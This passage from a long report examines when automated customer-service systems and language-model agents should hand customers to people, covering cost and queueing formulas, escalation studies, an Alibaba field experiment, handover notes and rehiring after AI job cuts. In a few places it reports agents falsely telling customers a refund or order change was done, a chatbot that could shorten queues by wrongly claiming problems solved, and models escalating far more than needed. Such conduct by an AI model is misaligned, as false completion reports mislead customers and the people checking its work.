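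The same formula gives the chance of success at which continuing becomes worthwhile:

| Share of failures caught | Cost of an uncaught failure | Success rate needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none occur | 20% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 85% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 92% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 72% |

In this example, catching 90% of failures instead of 50% does more to justify automation than halving the harm from each failure. A company that wants fewer transfers may therefore gain more from checking its database after each action than from making its system slightly more accurate.

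The calculation also leaves out employees' mistakes. If they make an uncaught mistake in 2% of cases, and each one counts as 4,000 seconds, transferring comes to 280 seconds and continuing to 254, so the system should keep the customer after all. That error rate is plausible, since operators at the bank Chu-Carroll and Carpenter studied apparently misrouted calls more often.

### Microsoft's VoiceDialer

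Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, worked out a rule for when a real phone system should transfer a caller to a person. Microsoft employees called the system, VoiceDialer, and said a colleague's name, which it tried to match to one of more than 20,000 directory entries. It transferred callers to an operator after a maximum number of mistakes, and no dialogue lasted more than four steps.

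About a year of logs covered roughly 60,000 sessions. VoiceDialer connected 45% of callers to the person they wanted, while 25% pressed a key for an operator and 13% hung up. It transferred another 12% after too many mistakes and 6% because it classified the name as missing from the directory.

Horvitz and Paek give a success rate of 66% for callers who neither hung up nor asked for an operator. The shares they report imply about 71%, or 45 out of 63. Rounding can't explain the difference, so one of the figures is probably wrong or measures something different.

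Researchers trained programs to predict, at each step of a call, how it would end and how long it would take. The programs used the prompts so far, the caller's key presses, the recogniser's confidence scores, and whether the same name kept appearing among the recogniser's guesses.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all callers | 86% | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Gain over guessing the most common ending | 17 points | 15 points | 19 points | 23 points |
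| Accuracy, leaving out callers who hung up | 90% | 80% | 75% | 82% |
| Gain over guessing the most common ending | 17 points | 13 points | 21 points | 23 points |

The first step was much more useful than the first exchange in the AT&T calls. This may be because a VoiceDialer caller's first answer usually contained the whole request, a single name. But the test calls don't seem to have been a typical sample. Guessing the most common ending at step 1 was right about 69% of the time, while no ending accounted for more than 45% of the full log.

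The predicted durations were off by about 4 to 15 seconds on average, depending on the ending and the step. Horvitz and Paek combined them with the predicted endings to estimate the total time of a call:

T = Σ p(oᵢ)(tᵢ + W) + Σ p(aⱼ)tⱼ

The oᵢ are the endings in which the caller reaches an operator, and the aⱼ are those in which VoiceDialer succeeds alone. Each p is the probability of that ending, and each t is the expected time with VoiceDialer. W is the time it takes to wait for an operator and get help. The system transfers the caller if T minus the time already spent is greater than W. If every ending took the same remaining time, this would be the b/H rule above.

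Horvitz and Paek then replayed logged calls with operator times from 0 to 120 seconds. When the operator time was zero, the rule transferred every caller who had eventually asked for an operator, and did so before they asked. As operator time increased, the share of callers transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve. When they included callers whom VoiceDialer had sent to an operator, the share fell more slowly, and the average time saved per call was larger but more variable. In a separate comparison with operator times of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, early transfers shortened calls on average and made their length more predictable.

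These results come from simulations, and Microsoft's callers never experienced the new rule. The results on early transfers also somewhat favour the rule, because they cover only callers who ended up with an operator anyway, and transferring those callers sooner usually saves time. The harder test is how often the rule transfers a caller whom VoiceDialer was about to connect.

The formula has no term for connecting a caller to the wrong colleague. This omission probably matters little in a company directory, where the caller soon hears the wrong voice and can try again, but it would be much more serious in a bank.

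### Asking one more question first

VoiceDialer's rule compares transferring the call now with letting it run its usual course. It omits the option of continuing for one more step and then deciding, which can be better than either.

Suppose the system has a 15% chance of helping, its attempt takes 40 seconds, and a person would take 200 seconds. Under the b/H rule, it should transfer the customer, because 15% is below 20%. But if a five-second question, such as whether the customer still has the card, would show for certain whether the system can help, asking it and then choosing takes an average of 5 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 200 = 181 seconds, compared with 200 for an immediate transfer.

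Shaikh included this possibility in the calculation for a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. At each step, the cost of the best policy is:

V(now) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V(next)]}

The system can escalate, which carries a penalty of γ plus the expected harm if the helper is wrong, where q is the helper's chance of being right. Or it can take one more step, at a penalty of κ, and choose again based on what that step reveals. Shaikh proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the evidence, the best policy is to escalate whenever the system's estimated chance of success is at or below a threshold, which can change from step to step.

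A more sophisticated rule won't help much if the estimates are bad. Shaikh also proved a limit on the extra loss that depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, and argues that improving them matters more than improving the rule. The experiment with real models used the same threshold throughout, so it didn't test whether planning ahead is worthwhile.

### The effect of the queue

A transfer also takes up an employee's time, which makes other customers wait. Suppose a single employee needs 120 seconds for a transferred caller, and five more customers join the queue before it clears. Together, those five wait about 600 seconds longer. If the transfer also takes 200 seconds of the caller's own time, the total is 800 seconds. A 40-second attempt by the automated system is then worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of success, rather than the 20% needed when only the caller's time counts. Between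 5% and 20%, the attempt saves time overall, but the caller would prefer the transfer.

Horvitz and Paek's rule uses the current wait, so it sends fewer people to operators at busy times, but it doesn't account for the delay that each transfer adds. An earlier paper, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004), combined predictions of failure with a model of call volume and service time, also using logged calls. A company can use such a model to decide when to transfer a call and to estimate how many operators it needs at peak times.

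Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object to the common practice of giving human help a fixed price. A team of experts can handle only so many cases an hour, so the price of sending them one more depends on how many are waiting. In their model, the system should escalate a case when:

expected harm of automating it > c + [V(n + 1) − V(n)]

Here c is the direct cost of a human review, and V(n) is the lowest expected future cost when n cases are with the experts. The difference in brackets is the delay cost added by one more case. It grows with the backlog, so a case has to be riskier to justify sending it to the experts when the queue is long.

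Wang and Rachev also consider what happens when the automated system gets worse. VoiceDialer's recognition declined as employees joined and left and nobody updated it. A less reliable system should send more cases to people, but the number of people available to handle them doesn't rise. Wang and Rachev prove that when demand and unreliability are together high enough, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. The company then has to hire staff, fix the system or accept fewer requests.

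Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, give a simple version of this limit for a chatbot backed by one employee:

Σ λₖ(1 − pₖ)/μₖ ≤ 1

For each type of request k, λₖ is its share of arrivals, pₖ is the chatbot's best success rate on it, and μₖ is the employee's chance of finishing one such request in one time slot. If one request arrives each minute and the employee needs five minutes on average, the chatbot must resolve at least 80% of requests for the employee to keep up. At 70%, the backlog would keep growing under any transfer rule.

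The companies in this model don't know the success rates or service times in advance. Montanari and colleagues propose a method that learns them while managing the queue, and it beat simpler methods in simulations with invented data. The method counts each request as either resolved or passed to the employee, so it would count a silent failure as resolved. A chatbot could therefore keep the queue short by wrongly telling customers that their problems were solved.

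Shorter average handling times don't guarantee shorter waits either. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this with a standard formula for a single queue:

average wait = λE[S²] / 2(1 − λE[S])

λ is the number of arrivals per minute and S is the time an employee spends on a request. Because S is squared in the numerator, a few very long cases add a lot to everyone's wait.

For example, suppose every request takes an employee ten minutes. With AI, nine out of ten take two minutes, but one in ten takes 50 because the employee has to undo a mistake. The average time per request falls to 6.8 minutes, but if a request arrives every 20 minutes on average, the average wait rises from 5 minutes to 9.6. If one arrives every 11 minutes on average, the wait falls from 50 minutes to about 30, because the time saved matters more when the employee is nearly always busy.

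A queue can also be a reason to transfer. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a first-line employee who can keep working on a problem or pass it to an expert. When new customers are waiting for that employee, transferring the current one frees the employee to serve them. In one numerical example with room for six waiting customers, transferring whenever at least three were waiting gave nearly the highest profit. This reason to transfer doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can serve everyone at once, so the only relevant queue is the one for the person who takes its transfers.

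### Whether language models weigh the costs

A programmer can build any of these rules into an ordinary phone system, but a language-model agent often has to decide for itself when to transfer a user, based on written instructions like those in the simulated bank. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make this choice.

They used a simpler rule than the formulas above. Asking a person costs c_ℓ. Acting costs nothing if the model is right and c_w if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)c_w. The model should escalate when p is below:

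1 − c_ℓ/c_w

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 75%. The earlier formula gives the same result when the attempt takes no time and nobody catches any failures.

The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films someone would rate higher. Each case usually came with a sentence about how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

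DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line through each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They called the point where the line crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
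| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, so a single threshold is only a rough summary.

The instructions in this part of the experiment didn't say how bad a mistake was compared with asking, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake was about twice as bad as asking, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it was more than 12 times as bad. A company that switches models without specifying this ratio could therefore accidentally change its transfer rate by a large amount. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than its smaller version, so size did not predict caution. In a different test, about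 declining to answer questions, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* puts the natural threshold of another model, Qwen 80B, at about 67.5% confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the sentence about accuracy and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), this inferred estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. The method is indirect, and the sentence about accuracy might have made models more cautious by indicating that they could be wrong. If so, removing it explains some of the apparent overconfidence.

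An average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments that people might find toxic. A support agent that made similar errors could transfer too many billing questions and too few fraud reports, even if its overall transfer rate looked right.

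### Telling a model what mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
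| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither stating the costs nor allowing reasoning helped much alone, but together they raised the score by 17 points, probably because the model needs to reason through a little arithmetic to compare the costs. GPT-5-mini gained from stated costs even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely.

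They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the prompt, find the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 98–100% of cases for every dataset and wording, including the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

This near-perfect result relied on the accuracy figures in the prompts. Without them, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When a mistake was counted as four times as bad as asking, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught it to use a probability of success but not to estimate one, and a support agent usually has to do both.

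### Newer tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence threshold in the instructions to indicate when a model should guess, but later experiments suggest this is not enough.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly declined more often as the penalty rose, even on very hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

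GPT-5-mini thus responded to costs in one study but not in the other. The tasks differed in several ways, but the most important is probably that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model how likely it was to be right, while Wang and colleagues had it estimate this itself and then act on its estimate.

Setting a threshold for answering barely affects whether some small models answer, even when they are also given the chance that the answer is correct. Moon (2026) reports this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which tested versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

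Moon also found that, at a stated threshold of 75%, telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Adding "or transfer the customer" to an agent's instructions could similarly mislead a company by producing many more transfers without making the agent any better at choosing whom to transfer.

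Larger models do somewhat better. Moon describes an earlier test in which four frontier models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) required agents to decide when to pay for more expensive help from a research tool. GPT-5.4 never used the tool on the 115 questions that required it, and gave up on 45 of them. On a different set of tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the best score for economical choices among the agents tested, 53.6%. None of these experiments includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026 or measures transfers to a real employee, so they are better evidence of what a company should test than of how current agents behave.

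### Keeping the threshold outside the model

A company can instead have the model output its confidence and use ordinary code to apply the threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this on their hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, scored so that declining every question earns zero. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, because they still assigned too much confidence to some wrong answers.

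Correcting the confidence scores first can help, but the correction may not work on new questions. Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a threshold of 75%, the outside rule did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply. A bank that corrects its agent's scores using password questions should therefore test the corrected scores on disputes before relying on them there.

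*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar approach for content moderation. A separate program estimates whether the language model's decision is right, then accepts it or sends it to a reviewer. The company sets the threshold for review using cases that it kept out of training, weighing the money wasted on reviewing correct decisions against the errors that get through. A review costs the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly pay, which is easy to measure, but someone still has to put a price on the errors.

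### Whose costs count

Companies and customers would often disagree about when a chatbot should transfer a customer to a person. Dada and colleagues interviewed executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support services for universities and colleges. They conclude that a chatbot's time costs the company almost nothing, so the most profitable chatbot tries everything it can before transferring anyone.

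Suppose the system could make one more attempt to resolve a customer's problem, which would take 40 seconds and succeed 5% of the time, while a person would take 200 seconds to resolve it. The attempt would save the customer 10 seconds on average (5% of 200), so it would lengthen the call by an average of 30 seconds. The company would pay almost nothing for the attempt and avoid one transfer in 20, so it would always want the system to try again, even though the customer would prefer an immediate transfer.

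The company does lose money if customers leave. Horvitz and Paek's fuller formula adds a cost for losing a caller who hangs up, and separate costs for operators, waiting time and frustration with the system's errors. They suggest finding out what callers would pay to avoid a bad experience, but they didn't measure any of these costs.

Dada and colleagues also model how customers respond. In their numerical examples, each period with an employee or chatbot counts as 1 unit of inconvenience for the customer, and each period after an abrupt transfer counts as 2. Customers choose between a chatbot, an employee and leaving, so a company that wastes their time loses business. The chatbot can improve service in this model, because employees with fewer customers can spend longer on each problem. But the model assumes that customers know in advance how well each option performs, whereas a real customer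 may not discover that the chatbot can't handle disputes until the third attempt. A customer disputing a card charge also can't take the dispute to another bank.

The company's and the customer's interests probably differ even more over uncaught errors than over waiting. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer loses the money, while the company may count the conversation as a success. In the earlier formula, the company would use a small L and the customer a large one, so they could reach opposite decisions about the same request. When the Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer, it moved part of that cost from the customer to the company. But many customers with smaller losses will never file a claim, so the company still has less reason than they do to prevent such errors.

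The harm from an error also depends on the action. A wrong answer about opening hours may waste a trip, while a wrongly closed account could leave someone unable to pay rent. An agent that has 90% confidence in each action could reasonably give the opening hours and ask a person to approve the closure in the same conversation.

Customers also know how much waiting or trying again would inconvenience them, which no system can measure. The 25% of VoiceDialer callers who pressed a key for an operator chose a person, although some might have waited longer as a result. A service could tell callers the expected wait and let them choose between waiting and making another attempt, but the company would still determine the wait by deciding how many operators to employ.

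## What happens after the transfer

In a large field experiment at Alibaba, employees who took over a request that was beyond the system did about as well as usual, though they took longer. They did much worse when the customer was already angry. Most transfer rules are nevertheless based on the assumption that an employee needs the same time, and succeeds as often, whatever the system did first.

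### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-day test in August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The test involved 647 freelancers who answered customers' written chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to work with a language-model agent, and the other 345 worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, apparently including the two weeks before the agent started.

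The agent could take only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of Taobao's chats and 5.8% of those in the data. In the treatment group, the agent answered these chats while a worker supervised, whereas workers in the control group handled them from start to finish. Supervisors could take over at any time, and two monitoring programs could also call them in. One checked for requests that had moved beyond the agent's abilities (technical escalation), and the other for frustration or doubt (emotional escalation).

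In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over, asked about the order number, found that the customer hadn't claimed back a service fee, and refunded the rest.

On the standardised problems, chats in the treatment group were about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

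They then matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that control workers had handled alone. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
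| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The durations differ from the percentages in the paper because those percentages come straight from a logarithmic scale. For example, an increase listed as 40.8% in the paper is actually about 50%.

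After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout. This estimate is rough, and the true difference could be a loss or gain of nearly 0.2 points. Trying the agent first added 21% to the time.

When each row is weighted by its share of chats, customers who never reached a person accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in ratings, and emotional escalations for roughly a fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in chats without an escalation to the agent's communication style, because these customers didn't come back more often. That seems plausible, but a customer who believed a wrong answer might also not come back within a week.

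The agent dates from May 2024, and a current model would probably need rescuing less often than in 65% of chats.

### Why angry customers were harder to help

Emotional escalations tended to come late. The paper's averages suggest that they came after about seven exchanges between the agent and the customer, compared with about three for technical escalations. By the time a worker arrived, the customer had already spent a long time without making progress.

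Workers also seem to have put less effort into helping these customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model rated the workers as proactive in 44% of these chat transcripts, compared with 58% after a technical escalation, and rated their solutions as less specific. The workers' empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues link this to *learned helplessness*, the tendency to stop trying after concluding that effort makes no difference.

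An 11% drop in messages is small next to a loss of almost a full rating point, so reduced effort probably explains only part of the lower rating. Some of the drop in messages may also come from angry customers who stopped replying.

The comparison between kinds of escalation is weaker than the experiment as a whole because Alibaba assigned workers at random, but which customers became angry was not random. The matching accounted for factors such as the type of problem and the mood of the customer's first message. However, every chat in the emotional group had gone badly by definition, while the control chats had only started out the same way. Some of the angry customers would have been angry with a person too, so the harm done by the agent and a late transfer is probably smaller than 0.93 points. For chats without an escalation, the harm is probably larger than the 0.86-point drop in customer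 ratings, because those chats were probably the easier ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that workers who stepped in on their own did better because they stepped in earlier. But these workers chose which chats to enter, and may have chosen the ones they could save. Alibaba could test this explanation by randomly varying the level of frustration at which the monitoring program calls a worker.

The pay scheme may also have contributed. Workers earned money for each chat, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats outside the agent's range. If there was no bonus for the agent's chats, a worker who won back an angry customer earned no more than one who did the minimum. This can't explain why workers tried harder after technical escalations, which paid the same, but it suggests that a company relying on people to rescue its failed chats should pay them for doing it well.

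### Chats the agent never touched

In both groups, the other 94% of chats went straight to people. In these chats, customers rated the treated workers 0.09 points higher than the control workers, and the treated workers' chats were 1.8% shorter.

Workers usually had about three chats open at once. With the agent answering some of them, treated workers switched away from each remaining chat slightly less often and spent about six fewer seconds away from it, compared with an average of 213 seconds. They had just as many chats open as before, so the gain probably came from having fewer replies to write. The bonus could also have drawn their attention to the chats where a better rating meant more money.

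A gain of 0.09 points on 94% of chats outweighs a loss of 0.41 points on 6%, which is why average ratings across all chats did not fall. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once the agent took more than about 18% of chats. But the effects might change, since a busier agent would also free more of the workers' time.

### What a useful handover contains

An employee who takes over needs to know what the customer wants, what the system tried, what it changed and why it stopped. For the strange card charge, the system might note that the customer wrote "I never bought anything from this shop", that it checked the customer's identity and froze the card, and that it did not file a dispute because the customer had lent the card to a relative.

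The employee needs the customer's own words because the system may have put the problem in the wrong category. A list of the changes the system already made keeps the employee from freezing the card or filing the dispute a second time. The employee also needs to know why the system stopped, to see whether the difficult part is the problem or the customer's mood.

Poser, Singh and Bittner interviewed six people who had worked in customer support or built chatbots for it for *Hybrid Service Recovery*. The interviewees wanted handovers to follow a short, standard layout, like a support ticket, with the customer's identity, the reason for the request, what the chatbot had tried and a recommended solution. Five other experts then looked at a prototype and found it useful, but warned that a chatbot that picks the wrong category at the start may go on to ask the wrong questions and record misleading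 answers. The summary would then pass the misunderstanding on to the employee.

One protection is to show the customer the summary first and let them correct it or limit what it includes, as the chatbot software company Rasa recommends in a developer guide. The guide's sample form, about a disputed fee for changing a booking, records that the agent looked up the policy and changed no booking, and leaves open whether an exception applies. Rasa warns against adding a guessed solution, an invented level of urgency or an unsupported claim that staff have approved something.

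The customer can't check everything, though. The shopping agent that reported two completed T-shirt changes when one order was unchanged could have put the same false claim in a handover note, and the customer would have had no reason to correct it. The list of changes should therefore come from the company's database, not from the agent's account.

Many products already pass information to the employee who takes over. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio can transfer the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add a written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the employee in the same email thread. The documentation for these products shows that employees receive the information, but not that they understand it.

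More information doesn't always help an employee who has three chats open. In *Don't Throw It Over the Fence!*, Poser, Hackbarth and Bittner (2022) designed a handover screen around employees' limited attention. They report that it kept mental effort manageable in a prototype test, which did not involve live customers.

### Summaries compared with starting again

A company could measure the value of a handover note by randomly giving employees a transcript, a summary or nothing, then comparing how long each case takes and how often customers return. In the closest large trial, at two hospitals in western China, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about medical history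 and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. For patients who hadn't used it, the specialist's report gave only age and sex.

Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the chatbot's reports, compared with 4 seconds for reports on patients who hadn't used it. They rated the chatbot's reports 3.7 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.7 for the others. Patients who had used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Having staff help patients use the chatbot made no significant difference.

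The reports don't seem to have replaced the specialists' own judgment. Tao and colleagues trained a program to predict, from the specialists' notes alone, whether a patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance.

Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they talked for 6.7 minutes in total instead of 4.4. They probably didn't mind much, since waits in these hospitals averaged over half an hour. But a customer who would otherwise have reached an employee immediately would lose time this way.

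The trial is good evidence that handing over a report helps more than handing over almost nothing. It can't separate the effect of the report from the effect of patients having practiced describing their symptoms, and it didn't test a full transcript. The handover was also planned, and patients who have just finished giving a chatbot their history are likely to be in a better mood than customers whose chatbot has just failed.

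Tests with AI agents on both sides offer a rough comparison of transcripts and summaries. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over programming tasks that another agent had left unfinished. The new agent received either the files alone, or the files with a complete log, a summary or structured notes. Where the same kind of model, Qwen, worked on both sides, the results were:

| What the new agent received | Tasks solved, out of 181 |
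|---|---|
| Files only | 84 (46%) |
| Files and complete log | 95 (52%) |
| Files and summary | 93 (51%) |
| Files and structured notes | 92 (51%) |

These gaps are small, and the summary and notes did almost as well as the much longer log. The extra information seemed to help most when the first agent had already hit a failure and tried to fix it. In those cases, the new agent solved 11 of 31 tasks with the files alone and 14 or 15 when it also had the log, the summary or the notes. Most customer service transfers also follow a failure, but an employee reads much more slowly than a coding agent and so has more reason to prefer the summary.

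Support cases are often transferred more than once, for example when an employee passes a disputed charge to a fraud specialist. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of AI agents that passed on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the information loss occurred when an agent summarised an earlier summary, rather than in the first summary. A support system can avoid this by keeping the original conversation attached, so that the specialist's summary is based on what the customer wrote.

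### Fewer cases, but harder ones

An agent that solves the easy cases leaves employees with the difficult ones, so their work shrinks less than the number of transfers does. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) shows the arithmetic. If the cases left to people used to take up 40% of all working hours and each now takes 50% longer, those cases alone will take up 60% of the original hours, however small a share of all cases they are. Checking the agent's work and fixing its mistakes take additional time.

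An eight-day experiment in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) suggests that the conversations left for employees take longer when a system automates more of the total. A company randomly split its customers between an older scripted bot and a new language-model agent, with over 17,000 conversations in each group. The bot automated 63.3% of its conversations, and the agent automated 80.8%. The share left for employees was therefore 48% lower with the agent (19.2% versus 36.7%), but employees' time per conversation, averaged over all conversations, was only 34% lower. If employees spent time only on conversations that weren't automated, those conversations took about 26% longer on average with the agent than with the bot.

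The new agent doesn't seem to have cut transfers simply by leaving customers stuck. The share who made contact again within 24 hours fell from 25.6% to 21.9%, and the share who did so within five days fell from 42.7% to 39.8%. But average satisfaction was slightly lower, as it was for the standardised problems at Alibaba.

Because of that 26%, a manager who halves the team when transfers fall by half would leave each remaining employee with about a quarter more work.

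Employees may also get worse at the cases they no longer see. Wang and colleagues compare two ways of organising the work. In one, some employees only supervise the agent, which might help them notice frustration earlier. But they would spend their days with customers whom the agent had already annoyed, and could get out of practice with ordinary problems. In the other, which Alibaba uses, everyone supervises the agent and also handles their own chats. This keeps their skills fresh but leaves them less time to watch the agent. Alibaba's workers started only about a fifth of the takeovers, and monitoring programs started the rest.

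These claims are still mostly untested. Alibaba tried only the second arrangement, and its 17-day experiment was too short to measure a loss of skill. The risk may be greatest for new employees, who would normally learn on simple cases. Workers in the experiment had been in the job for about a year on average, so in a few years most of a similar team could have never handled simple cases.

### Companies that cut staff and rehired

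In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 90 jobs. Of these, 45 were in customer service, where the bank had introduced an AI voice bot to answer calls, American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. But the Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones.

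The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the 45 jobs unnecessary, and offered the employees the choice to stay or leave.

Both sides may have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week off employees while the total number of calls grows by more than that. The bank needed to know how much work remained for people, which it couldn't work out from the number of calls the bot handled.

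People often cite the payments company Klarna as a second example. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the company stopped hiring for over a year and announced in 2024 that AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" and that the company would invest in human support. The reversal was limited. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was hiring only freelance customer service agents and would otherwise still not replace employees who left.

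The Associated Press reporter Cathy Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* that such cases are common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang". Nobody knows how common they are, and news coverage is a poor guide because a bank that apologises to its staff makes headlines, while a company whose cuts worked out usually doesn't.

Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* (National Technology News, 2026) reports that only a fifth of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had cut agent staffing because of AI. If half of that fifth rehire, they would make up only about one department in ten. Gartner says that most recent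 cuts had more to do with the wider economy than with automation alone, so some companies may rehire because business has picked up, even if their AI works as planned.

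## Access to a person: customers, companies and the law

A company that automates its customer service decides how many employees to keep and how easily customers can reach them. Customers often ask for a person when the automated system would probably have been quicker. Companies pay for the employee's time, so they have a reason to make it hard to reach one. Many VoiceDialer callers, for example, pressed a key for an operator. A company can reduce such requests by improving the system or by removing the key.

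### Why customers skip the chatbot

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent experience with either a chatbot or a live agent. Almost four fifths of the chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who spoke to an agent. But chatbots resolved 34–42% of requests, compared with 79–87% for agents. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 2.2 for chatbots and 3.1 for agents.

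With a success rate like that, it often makes sense to skip the chatbot. If waiting for an agent and talking to one takes ten minutes, a chatbot with a 40% chance of success has to take less than four minutes to be worth trying. However, the survey relied on people's memories, and the two groups may have had different kinds of problems.

Kagan and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether people avoid chatbots even when using one would save time. They use the term *gatekeeper process* for a service with an imperfect first stage and a possible second stage with an expert. Examples include a chatbot backed by employees and a receptionist who can answer some questions.

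Participants chose 33 times between an agent and a chatbot. The agent always solved the problem but had a queue. The chatbot had no queue, but if it failed, the participant had to queue for an agent. Participants knew how long each stage would take and how likely the chatbot was to succeed. Before they could collect a fixed payment and leave, they had to sit through three of their choices, picked at random, so slower choices could keep them there longer.

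For example, if every stage takes 20 seconds, the agent's route takes 40 seconds. The chatbot's route takes 20 seconds, plus another 40 if it fails. With a 75% chance of success, the chatbot's route averages 30 seconds, so someone who only wants to finish quickly should pick the chatbot.

When the two-stage route was faster on average, roughly 10% to 70% of participants still took the slower one, depending on the version of the experiment and the time at stake.

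The first experiment, with 597 participants after checks, separated three possible reasons:

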